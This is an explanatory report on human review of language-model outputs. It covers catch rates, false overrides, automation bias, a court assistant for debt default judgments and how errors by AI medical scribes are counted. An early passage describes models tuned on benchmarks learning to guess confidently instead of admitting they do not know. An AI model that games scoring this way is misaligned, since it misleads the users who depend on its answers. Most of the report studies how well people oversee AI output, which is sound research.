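# Human review of language-model outputs in operation: gold-standard checks, live monitoring and when reviewers catch mistakes

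## What human review of model outputs is and how it is measured

In human review of model outputs, people check what a language model produces. A language model is a program that generates text after training on a very large collection of writing. Organisations use these programs to draft letters, summarise records, write software and answer customers' questions. Reviewers may check each output before anyone uses it or examine a selection afterwards. The practice is common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 74% of the 86 deployed AI systems Pan and colleagues studied relied primarily on human evaluation.

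### Why a person checks the output

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew the date. In three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

Language models learn patterns in text, but birthdays follow no pattern, since nothing about a person's name or job predicts the date. A model can still produce a date in the right format. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text. If that share is 20%, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training could in principle teach the model to answer "I don't know". But most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and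 nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with one chance in 365 of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are in effect teaching them to guess.

A fluent falsehood from a language model is usually called a hallucination. Hallucinations trouble organisations because a wrong date looks just like a right one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that such errors arise from ordinary requests and are hard to detect when the wording is confident or the reader lacks expertise. Organisations therefore have a person review the model's output. The reviewer mostly adds access to other evidence, such as a colleague's personnel file, and adds very little by only judging whether a sentence is plausible.

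### Approval review and sample audit

In an approval review, a person must accept each output before it is used, with the aim of stopping every error. For example, a clerk might compare every date with the personnel file before a birthday card goes out. In a sample audit, a person checks a selection of outputs, usually after use, to estimate how often the system is wrong. An office that sends 10,000 cards a year might check 300 of them, which would leave most errors uncorrected.

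The difference can matter legally. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has draft guidance on automated decisions that significantly affect people, such as refusing them a benefit or a job. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), human involvement is meaningful only if it happens before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Ad hoc spot checks do not qualify, because they leave some decisions unchecked.

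An audit estimates the error rate with a known margin of error. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance that *n* independently chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. An auditor who finds no errors can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *q* that makes this chance less than 5%, which means any *q* above roughly 3/*n*. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies this rule to 140 briefs that a language model drafted without a single natural error. The clean record supports only the claim that the error rate is below 2.1%. Even that is generous, because the briefs came from only 20 packets of material and so were not really independent. To support a claim of fewer than one error in a thousand, an auditor would need about 3,000 outputs in a row with no errors, though a small audit can quickly reveal that a system is bad.

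### Gold answers

To tell a wrong output from a right one, the auditor scores it against a gold answer, which is a reference answer that qualified people have made or confirmed. In the birthday example, the gold answer is the date in the personnel file. A gold set is a collection of inputs with their gold answers, which an organisation can reuse to measure a model or a reviewer.

A live output usually has no gold answer, because organisations generally use models to produce answers they don't already have. Someone has to make the gold answer afterwards, by going back to the source documents or redoing the task from scratch. That can take as long as the work the model was supposed to save, which is a large part of why organisations do it for samples and seldom for every output.

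Long-form text and code often have no single correct answer to check against (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). Two good summaries of the same meeting, for example, may have almost no sentences in common. The gold answer may then be a list of points that any acceptable summary must contain, and qualified people may disagree about what belongs on it. Some organisations use an automatic grader, often itself a language model, for part of the scoring, and then have to check its scores against human ones.

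### The catch rate and the false override rate

Three numbers describe how an approval review performs:

- The error rate, *e*, is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong before review.
- The catch rate, *c*, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects.
- The false override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects or makes wrong.

If a fraction *e* of a model's outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches a fraction *c* of those errors, then *e*(1 − *c*) of all outputs are errors that pass review.

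In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 outputs, 40 are wrong, and a reviewer catches 40% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5% of the correct ones.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Correct outputs | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The reviewer passes 24 errors in 1,000 outputs, which matches the formula (0.04 × 0.6 = 2.4%). The reviewer also rejects 64 outputs, of which only 16 contain errors. Three-quarters of the rejections are therefore wrong, even though the false override rate is only 5%, because that rate applies to 960 correct outputs and there are only 40 errors to catch.

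The effect of the 48 false overrides depends on what happens to the rejected outputs. If they go back for a second look, the overrides only add time. If the reviewer replaces all 48 with wrong outputs, the final count is 24 + 48 = 72 errors, compared with 40 without review. With these numbers, review reduces errors only if the reviewer replaces fewer than 16 of the 960 correct outputs, or about 1.7%, with wrong ones.

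Both rates are measured because a reviewer can always raise the catch rate by rejecting more outputs, and one who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes good oversight as stepping in on erroneous outputs while leaving a well-functioning system alone, and it counts the risks that human intervention introduces alongside those of the AI. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem in signal detection, the theory of how people pick out a signal from noise. In that theory, *c* is a hit rate and *f* is a false-alarm rate.

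### Why accuracy and approval rates prove little

A reviewer who approved all 1,000 outputs without reading them would be right about 960 of them, an overall accuracy of 96%. The reviewer in the table made the right call on 16 wrong outputs and 912 correct ones, 928 in all, or 92.8%. Overall accuracy therefore ranks the reviewer who caught no errors above the one who caught 16. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1, so the score mostly reflects how a reviewer handles correct outputs.

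Approval rates don't prove that reviewers catch errors either. The reviewer in the table approves 93.6% of outputs, but someone who rejected 64 outputs at random would have the same approval rate and catch, on average, two or three of the 40 errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that organisations track rejection and correction rates, reasons for rejection and the time reviewers spend. It also warns that a high correction rate is not in itself a sign of good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

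To learn the catch rate, an organisation has to know which outputs were wrong, including those the reviewer approved. Rechecking the 64 rejected items would confirm the 16 catches but would not find the 24 misses. Somebody must also sample the 936 approved outputs and make gold answers for the sample. This is slow because only 2.6% of the approved outputs are wrong. A sample of 100 would contain two or three errors on average, and about one such sample in sixteen would contain none. Alternatively, the organisation can slip known wrong items, called planted errors, into the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer stops.

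A reviewer's catch rate can also change with the errors they are shown. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested people who checked the matches proposed by commercial face recognition software. Even untrained reviewers caught some false matches. As the experimenters made the software's settings stricter, it produced fewer false matches, but the remaining ones were harder to spot. At the strictest setting, the share that people caught fell by more than half. Face matching is a different task from reading text, but the same thing could plausibly happen with a language model whose developers remove its obvious mistakes first. Suppose the error rate *e* falls from 4% to 2% and the catch rate *c* falls with it from 40% to 20%. The rate of errors that get through drops from 2.4% to 1.6%, a reduction of a third. It would have dropped by half if the catch rate had stayed the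 same. Reviewers may also pay less attention when errors are rare.

### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong output without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. For example, a reviewer might approve a letter with the wrong date while the right one is open on the next screen. A person makes an error of omission by failing to notice a problem because the machine did not point it out, as when a reviewer approves a summary that leaves out a payment deadline. Errors of omission are perhaps harder to avoid, since nothing on the page prompts the reviewer to look for what is missing.

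The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both in a simulated flight task with 80 undergraduates. The participants kept a moving target centred on a screen while watching a map and gauges, and had to respond to 100 events. Half the participants had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Participants knew that it could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka found that people with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for those without it. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one participant followed none.

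The people using the aid estimated its reliability at about 82%, when it was 94%, and followed it anyway. They gave more correct responses overall than the unaided group, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68, but this total did not show how badly they did on the events where the aid failed. The participants were undergraduates using a simulator, so the results may not apply to professionals doing their own jobs. However, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, found a closely related problem in both experts and novices. This was complacency, in which people monitor a machine less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. Simple practice did not remove it.

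Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without a check that could reveal an error. Its causes include automation bias and the way an organisation arranges the work. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruiting manager whose software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated decisions, although a person clicked the button. The manager may still review green candidates carefully, so a single catch rate for the whole queue would hide the problem.

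In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, an automated system compared tax records with the income welfare claimants had reported and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, reports that many staff processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. Software that asks for permission at every step can have a similar effect. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

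Reviewers' effort, such as the working time they log, is also not enough to show whether they catch mistakes. In a controlled study that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, 36 people oversaw an AI system that wrote software. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks that did not test for those defects.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include certain uses in biometrics and the administration of justice. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware of automation bias, but it does not set a catch rate. After an amending law of July 2026, the high-risk rules are due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built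 into regulated products, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

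## A Los Angeles court: gold answers and cited recommendations

When a company sues someone over an unpaid debt and the defendant never responds, the court can enter a default judgment, which means the company wins without a trial and may then be able to take part of the defendant's wages. Defendants respond in only 6% of the debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so the court's staff usually have to find mistakes in the company's papers without the defendant's help. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built a language-model assistant for this work and tested whether it helped.

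They studied cases brought by debt buyers, companies that buy overdue debts and then sue for the money. Under California law, among other things, the complaint must state when the debtor last paid, evidence in a sworn declaration must support that date, and the company must have sued within four years of it. The average file is about 55 pages long. The court sends as many as 30,000 debt collection requests a year to staff, who check over a dozen requirements in each. From weekly requests and available attorney hours, Worledge and colleagues estimate that each case gets about four minutes, or less than five seconds a page. Even so, Stanford Law School calls the court a national leader for checking these requests at all.

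Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found 4% had a major defect that should have barred the judgment, such as a lawsuit filed too late. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the company should have had to correct first. If the 4% rate held for all 30,000 requests, the court would enter about 1,200 judgments a year that it should have refused. Because the audit covered only 188 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 8%.

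Worledge and colleagues drew about half of their sample from requests for judgment, whatever the outcome. This half can show how many bad requests the staff stopped, which a sample of granted cases can't. Among 92 such requests, six had major defects, but the court rejected none on the grounds studied. Six is a small number, but the result suggests that the staff missed defects far more often than they rejected good cases.

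### Making the gold answers

Worledge and colleagues had to make new gold answers because staff had made the court's past decisions under the same time pressure. A practising lawyer, supervised by a law professor, worked with the court's judges and research attorneys to write guidelines for judging a file, which they revised several times. The guidelines break seven requirements into narrower questions, called sub-requirements. For instance, the rule about the last payment becomes separate questions about whether the complaint gives a date, whether the evidence supports it and whether the company sued in time.

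The lawyer then trained law students to mark each sub-requirement "satisfied", "not satisfied" or "unclear". A requirement failed if any of its sub-requirements failed. The students spent an average of 14.1 minutes on each case, more than three times what the court's staff can spare. They chose "unclear" for only 11 of 8,400 answers. Worledge and colleagues counted those 11 as failures when they scored the assistant, because it should flag anything doubtful, but left them out of the audit's error counts, so the audit figures are slightly cautious.

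Three students annotated each case independently, and the answer that at least two of them gave became the gold answer. If each student is wrong with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. This is 0.7% when *p* is 5% and 22% when *p* is 30%, so voting removes most occasional slips but helps much less on questions that most people find hard. It also can't correct a mistake in the guidelines, which all three students would repeat.

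### Cohen's kappa

Before taking the vote, Worledge and colleagues measured how often the students agreed. On the requirement concerning the charge-off balance, the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, they agreed 92% of the time. This does not by itself show that they reviewed the files carefully, because most files meet the requirement, and two students who marked nearly every file "satisfied" without opening it would also agree most of the time.

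Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the formula as

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. To find *p*ₑ, imagine that each person hands out answers at random but keeps to their usual proportions. If one marks a fraction *a* of files defective and the other a fraction *b*, then *p*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

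For the charge-off balance, kappa was only 0.50. Putting 0.92 and 0.50 into the formula gives a chance agreement of 0.84, which is what we would expect if both students marked about 9% of files defective. Here is how 1,000 files would then look:

| | Student B: not satisfied | Student B: satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A: not satisfied | 48 | 40 | 88 |
| Student A: satisfied | 40 | 872 | 912 |
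| Total | 88 | 912 | 1,000 |

The students agree on 920 files, or 92%, and would agree on about 840 by chance. They therefore reach 80 of the 160 possible agreements beyond chance, which is a kappa of 0.50. Of the 88 files in which student A finds a defect, student B also finds it in only 48, or 55%. The 92% mostly reflects good files, on which it is easy to agree.

Some statisticians think kappa is too harsh when one answer is very common. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three people classify 57 clinical trials. On one question they agreed 84% of the time, yet kappa was 0.04, because nearly all the trials had the same answer. Zec and colleagues recommend AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently. For the 1,000 files above, AC1 would be about 0.90, which would be misleading for a court that reviews these files to find the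 rare defects. Vanbelle and colleagues suggest also reporting agreement on the rarer finding separately, which is 55% here.

Kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.77 on four other requirements. The last two were whether the debtor had agreed to the debt and whether the file contained a sworn declaration, and the students never found a defect in either. They agreed 100% of the time, but chance agreement was also 100%, so kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. Their perfect agreement is not evidence that anyone could spot a defect if there were one.

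### How the assistant works

The assistant handles each sub-requirement separately, in five steps:

1. Software turns the filings, including scanned pages, into text and stores each page as a separate item.
2. A search program retrieves the 4 or 10 pages closest in meaning to the question.
3. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model from 2025, extracts the quotes and tables that bear on the question.
4. A matching program looks for each extract in the original filing. It tolerates small differences, replaces the extract with the exact text from the filing, and discards anything it can't find.
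5. GPT-4.1 receives the surviving extracts and writes a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them.

In one example, the assistant checks whether the complaint states a date of last payment and recommends "satisfied". Below the recommendation, it shows the sentence from page 2 that gives the date, 4 December 2022, and the user can open that page with the sentence highlighted. The user then makes the decision, so this is an approval review.

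Many systems write an answer first and look for sources afterwards, or do both at once. Worledge and colleagues chose to collect the quotes first because earlier research had found that this produced fewer unsupported claims. The fourth step guarantees that a quote is in the file, but not that it proves the point or that the search retrieved every relevant page. If one page gives a balance of $2,000 and another gives $2,400, a user who sees only a quote of the first figure has no reason to suspect that the second exists.

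"Not satisfied" can also be harder to check than "satisfied". A quote can show that a document exists, but the user has to go through the file to confirm that one is missing.

### What happened when law students used it

Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. All the students had 80 minutes of training, which a research attorney from the court helped to design. Each student then had up to ten minutes to review each of 12 cases and decide whether every requirement was satisfied. Both groups had the same files and the same checklist. The cases did not include the 20 that the researchers had used to develop the assistant.

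The analysis covered 204 case reviews in each group. Sixty-six students with 12 cases each would produce 792 reviews, and the paper gives no reason for analysing only 408. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement. Both differences were statistically significant. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88.4% without the assistant and 93.7% with it.

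However, a student who marked everything "satisfied" would have scored 93.8%, because only 89 of the 1,428 decisions in the 204 reviews concerned a real defect. Accuracy is therefore as poor a guide here as it was for the reviewer who approved 1,000 outputs unread, and precision and recall are more informative. Recall is the share of real defects that the students rejected. It resembles a catch rate, but it counts defects in the company's filing rather than the model's errors. Precision is the share of the students' rejections that were right.

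| Requirement | Defects | Recall, unaided | Recall, aided | Precision, unaided | Precision, aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 91% | 97% | 41% | 57% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 68% | 63% | 34% | 57% |
| Request consistent with complaint | 18 | 61% | 94% | 46% | 49% |
| Charge-off balance | 14 | 79% | 86% | 30% | 57% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 50% | 50% | 12% | 21% |

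Based on these percentages, unaided students caught about 67 of the 89 defects and aided students caught about 75, while wrongful rejections fell from about 144 to about 76. Around nine-tenths of the gain in accuracy therefore came from rejecting fewer good filings. This is a benefit because a wrongly rejected request has to go through the court again. But the court's staff had rejected none of the 92 requests in the audit. People who almost never reject anything have few wrongful rejections to avoid, so staff may gain much less accuracy than the students did, unless the assistant also leads them to catch more defects.

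The evidence that the aid helped students catch more defects is thin. Six of the eight extra catches came from one requirement, that the company may not request more than its complaint asked for. Worledge and colleagues attribute that increase to only one or two cases, which would mean that several students had reviewed the same defective files. On the other requirements, unaided students caught 56 of 71 defects and aided students caught 58. Of the 11 defects serious enough to bar a judgment, unaided students caught eight and aided students caught nine.

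With the assistant, recall on the debtor's address fell from 13 defects caught to 12. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, an earlier version of the paper with 217 reviews per group, also reported a fall on the charge-off balance, from 82% to 76%. Worledge and colleagues later dropped about a dozen cases, mostly because they lacked a third annotation, and recall on the charge-off balance now rises from 79% to 86%. So a handful of cases can decide whether the assistant appears to help or harm. Two or three mistakes in the gold answers could do the same, and the annotators agreed least on the charge-off balance, after allowing for chance.

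### What the reviewers added

The assistant alone was about 92.7% accurate. Students working with it were only one percentage point more accurate, and Worledge and colleagues don't show that this difference is statistically significant. On the consistency requirement, the students did slightly worse than the assistant alone (91% versus 93%).

An accuracy of 92.7% implies about 104 wrong recommendations. Worledge and colleagues found that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Under most requirements, they also found a few cases in which aided students followed a wrong recommendation and unaided students had answered correctly. These losses were smaller than the gains from following correct recommendations.

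The students also overruled the assistant when it was right. They made about 90 errors. If they caught more than half of the assistant's 104 wrong recommendations, at most 51 of their own errors came from following it, and roughly 40 or more came from rejecting correct advice or running out of time. The students were not rubber-stamping the recommendations, but wrongly overriding the assistant offset most of the benefit of catching its mistakes.

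### From the experiment to the court

The students were new to this work, while court staff often have months of experience and have handled hundreds of cases. The students also had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, which the court does not normally use. Judging by the time they spent on each requirement, unaided students took nearly six minutes on an average case and aided students a little over four. A four-minute limit would therefore hurt the unaided group more, which might make the assistant appear more helpful for catching defects. It might also appear to save less time, since both groups would reach the limit. Hurried staff might also stop reading the quotes.

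The website marked any unfinished requirement as "satisfied", so a defective requirement left unfinished counted as a missed defect. This probably happened more often to the unaided students, who were slower, and could explain some of the assistant's apparent advantage in recall. The rule would have favored the unaided students on accuracy, because most requirements were satisfied and an unfinished one was usually scored as correct.

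Another reason for caution about the assistant's own score is that the assistant uses the same sub-requirements as the guidelines behind the gold answers. If the guidelines are wrong about the law, the assistant would probably make the same mistake, and its answer would still count as correct. The California judge Karin Schwartz, in *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (2026), points out that a mistake built into a court-wide tool can recur far more consistently than one judge's mistake. Schwartz wants such tools to link to the record, so that a court can see what the tool reviewed and why it flagged an issue or failed to.

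A four-hour session also can't show whether people become careless after months of mostly correct recommendations. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court. According to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026), the project now has funding for testing in real court settings.

### Why a quote might help more than an explanation

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only if it helps them verify the answer. For example, if a program says that there is a way through a maze, a person has to solve the maze to check, unless the program also draws the path for them to follow. But a drawn path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there is no other way out. Similarly, when the assistant fails to find a document, the court's users can't conclude that the document doesn't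 exist.

Fok and Weld list 29 experimental comparisons. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and each time the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Twenty-one of the other 24 showed no such benefit, and three were ambiguous. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the comparisons themselves, from results that were already published.

More recent experiments also suggest that explanations make people more likely to follow advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change the share who correctly overrode wrong advice (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them).

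In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared explanations with sources. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a language model's answers, some of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Followed a correct answer | Followed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
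| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People followed wrong answers so often because the experimenters had picked questions that most people get wrong. Showing only sources reduced how often people followed wrong answers by ten points, while showing only explanations increased it. Showing both removed most of the benefit of sources. This matters for the court's assistant, which shows a written explanation with its quotes.

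It isn't clear that people used the sources to check anything, since 189 of the 308 participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never clicked on one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore suggests that the benefit may have come more from the sources' credibility than from their content. Low use seems common. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot tested.

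The court's assistant makes checking easier by putting the quote next to the recommendation. This probably matters, since *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found in five studies that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Explanations that made the AI's mistake more obvious reduced overreliance more. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes features that make an answer easier to verify from those that make it look more authoritative, though a citation can do both.

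Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, give an example of the danger. They asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, then showed them a language model's answer with passages from medical sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the passages supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive passages at random, so the passages may not have caused the whole difference.

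A quoted sentence can settle whether a debt complaint states a date, whereas a textbook passage about the right skin disease can still leave the diagnosis open. I expect quotes to help most with the court's simplest questions. They should help less with the chain of ownership, where the user has to connect several documents and aided students still missed half the defects. The court experiment can't test this, because the unaided group saw neither recommendations nor quotes. A third group, with recommendations but no quotes, would show how much the quotes contributed.

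## AI medical scribes: counting errors in free text

An AI scribe is a program that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. Speech recognition software turns the conversation into a transcript, and a language model writes the note from it. The clinician then corrects and accepts the draft, so this is an approval review. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires users to check each note before adding it to the patient's record. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) explain that a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device in Great Britain, and that this status depends on the clinician's review.

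In the Los Angeles study, students answered narrow questions about each file, so a majority vote could settle the gold answer. A clinical note has no single right wording. Reviewers can rate each note as a whole, but a high rating can hide a dangerous omission. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, evaluators rated the notes of six scribes "good" or "excellent", although all six left out words or information. To learn what went wrong, researchers therefore count individual errors, which requires something to compare the note with and a rule for what counts as an error.

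### What to compare a note with

In one simulated American consultation, the clinician proposes a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and immediately takes it back: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". One AI scribe's note reads "Thumb spica applied". A checker's chance of catching this mistake depends partly on whether they compare the note with the audio, a transcript, a clinician's own note or a checklist of facts.

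The audio is the closest record of what people said, and reviewers can use it to catch words the software misheard, but listening is slow. For *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018), Zhou, Blackley and colleagues had a student replay each recording at different speeds and look up partly inaudible drug orders in the patient's records. Even with this reference, people missed errors. Two annotators checked the same 33 notes and found 329 errors between them, but only 171 were found by both. Most of the rest were minor changes to ordinary English words.

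An audio recording also lacks anything nobody said aloud, such as the label on a box of tablets the patient holds up. In simulated medication histories, *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* found that adding video removed almost all omissions. People in the recording can be wrong too. If an interpreter mistranslates a dose, a note that repeats the mistake still matches the interpreter's words. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* used 20 scripted interpreter errors, so the experimenters knew what each speaker had meant.

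A transcript is much faster to search than audio, and a language model can read it. In the splint case, the transcript settles the question because it records the clinician's change of mind. But the checker has to follow the conversation to catch the error. A program that only searched for "thumb spica" would find the words and pass the note, as the court assistant's quote-matching step would.

However, comparing a note with the scribe's transcript won't catch mistakes in the transcript itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes a patient in England whose test result read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the coating of the nerves. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had the condition. If the speech recognition software lost the word, the note would match the transcript.

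A clinician's own note shows what a professional thought worth recording, but it makes a poor gold answer. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, over half the discrepancies of any severity were missing facts. Some of these may not be mistakes, since a concise note can legitimately leave facts out. But if the clinician forgot to write down a penicillin allergy, a reviewer using that note as the gold answer would wrongly count the allergy as invented if the AI scribe included it, and would miss the error if the scribe left it out.

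The last option is a checklist of facts that any acceptable note must contain. Fox and colleagues had language models build such lists from the transcripts. When they tested the method on consultations they had written themselves, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts the human authors had listed. A checklist suits free text because it ignores wording, and it is good for finding omissions, but it can't detect invented details. If the list for the splint consultation contained "wrist brace", a note that mentioned both the brace and the thumb spica would pass.

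Someone also has to decide which facts matter. When two language models rated the importance of the same details without guidance, they agreed barely more than expected by chance (kappa 0.18). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, but the models and the facts were also different.

### How "One note in three" counts errors

Fox and colleagues did their study at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI. They ran 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes. Fifty-seven were British primary-care consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated American ones, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One scribe wrote each note in two formats, which brought the total number of notes to 565. None of the scribes had access to a patient record.

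The researchers used the transcript as their reference and language models for most of the checking:

1. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, compared every note with its transcript twelve times. In eleven of these passes it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and in the twelfth for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors, or candidates.
2. The same model rated the importance of each candidate. The researchers dropped the least important, which left 5,898.
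3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separately tried to refute each remaining candidate. Their instructions were to reject it if they could defend the note as a paraphrase, a standard abbreviation or a justified inference, if the mistake was clinically immaterial, or if they were unsure.
4. Where the two models disagreed, which happened 812 times, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made the decision. In all, 618 candidates survived.
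5. Claude Opus 5 graded the survivors. An error is "critical" if it could plausibly change clinical action or safety, "supporting" if it makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and "peripheral" if it has no plausible consequence.

In this study, an error is a mismatch between note and transcript for which the models could not find a valid explanation. Two very different notes can be equally correct under this definition because neither has to resemble a reference note. Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) had at least one confirmed error.

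The splint accounts for 11 of the 618 findings. Two scribes made the mistake, one of them in both of its formats, and several passes flagged it. Fox and colleagues therefore think the 11 findings represent about two distinct errors. By the same method, they estimate that all 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. Duplicates can't inflate the 31.3%, because a note counts once however many errors it contains.

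The splint error also fitted none of the study's categories, which came from earlier research on scribes. The scribe had recorded a withdrawn suggestion as the final decision. It had not invented the splint, since the clinician did mention it, and it had not turned a "no" into a "yes". Some of the notes gave a different plan further down, so a clinician who read to the end might have noticed the mistake without the transcript.

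All 11 splint findings were graded critical, as were 476 of the 617 graded findings. The earlier steps had already removed most of the trivial errors, so the proportion of all scribe errors that are dangerous can't be inferred from these figures. The grades are somewhat uncertain. A physician among the researchers regraded 20 findings and raised the severity of four, while an independent clinician regraded 12 others and lowered it for three.

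### How the headline depends on the method

The 31.3% rate partly reflects the test conditions. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe called the patient "Gemzar", the name of a chemotherapy drug. A scribe connected to the patient's record would probably have had the right name. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. The overall rate also depends on the mix of consultations and scribes. It was 43.4% for the British recordings and 28.3% for the American ones. The scribe with two formats supplied half the notes and had the lowest rate, 21.3%, compared with 40.4% and 42.3% for the others. Giving each scribe equal weight would raise the overall rate to about 35%.

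The instructions to the checking models matter far more. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 recheck 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes under a lenient instruction. The model had to confirm a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even for something minor or arguable, rather than try to refute it.

| Checker and instruction | Candidates confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
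|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The notes and candidates were the same in every row. Changing the instruction raised the share of notes counted as faulty from about a quarter to nearly all. Changing the model while keeping the same strict instruction doubled the share. Adding a second model and a tiebreak to Claude Opus 5 barely changed it. Two scribe companies could therefore publish very different error rates for equally good products, and a hospital can compare the rates only if both companies used the same method.

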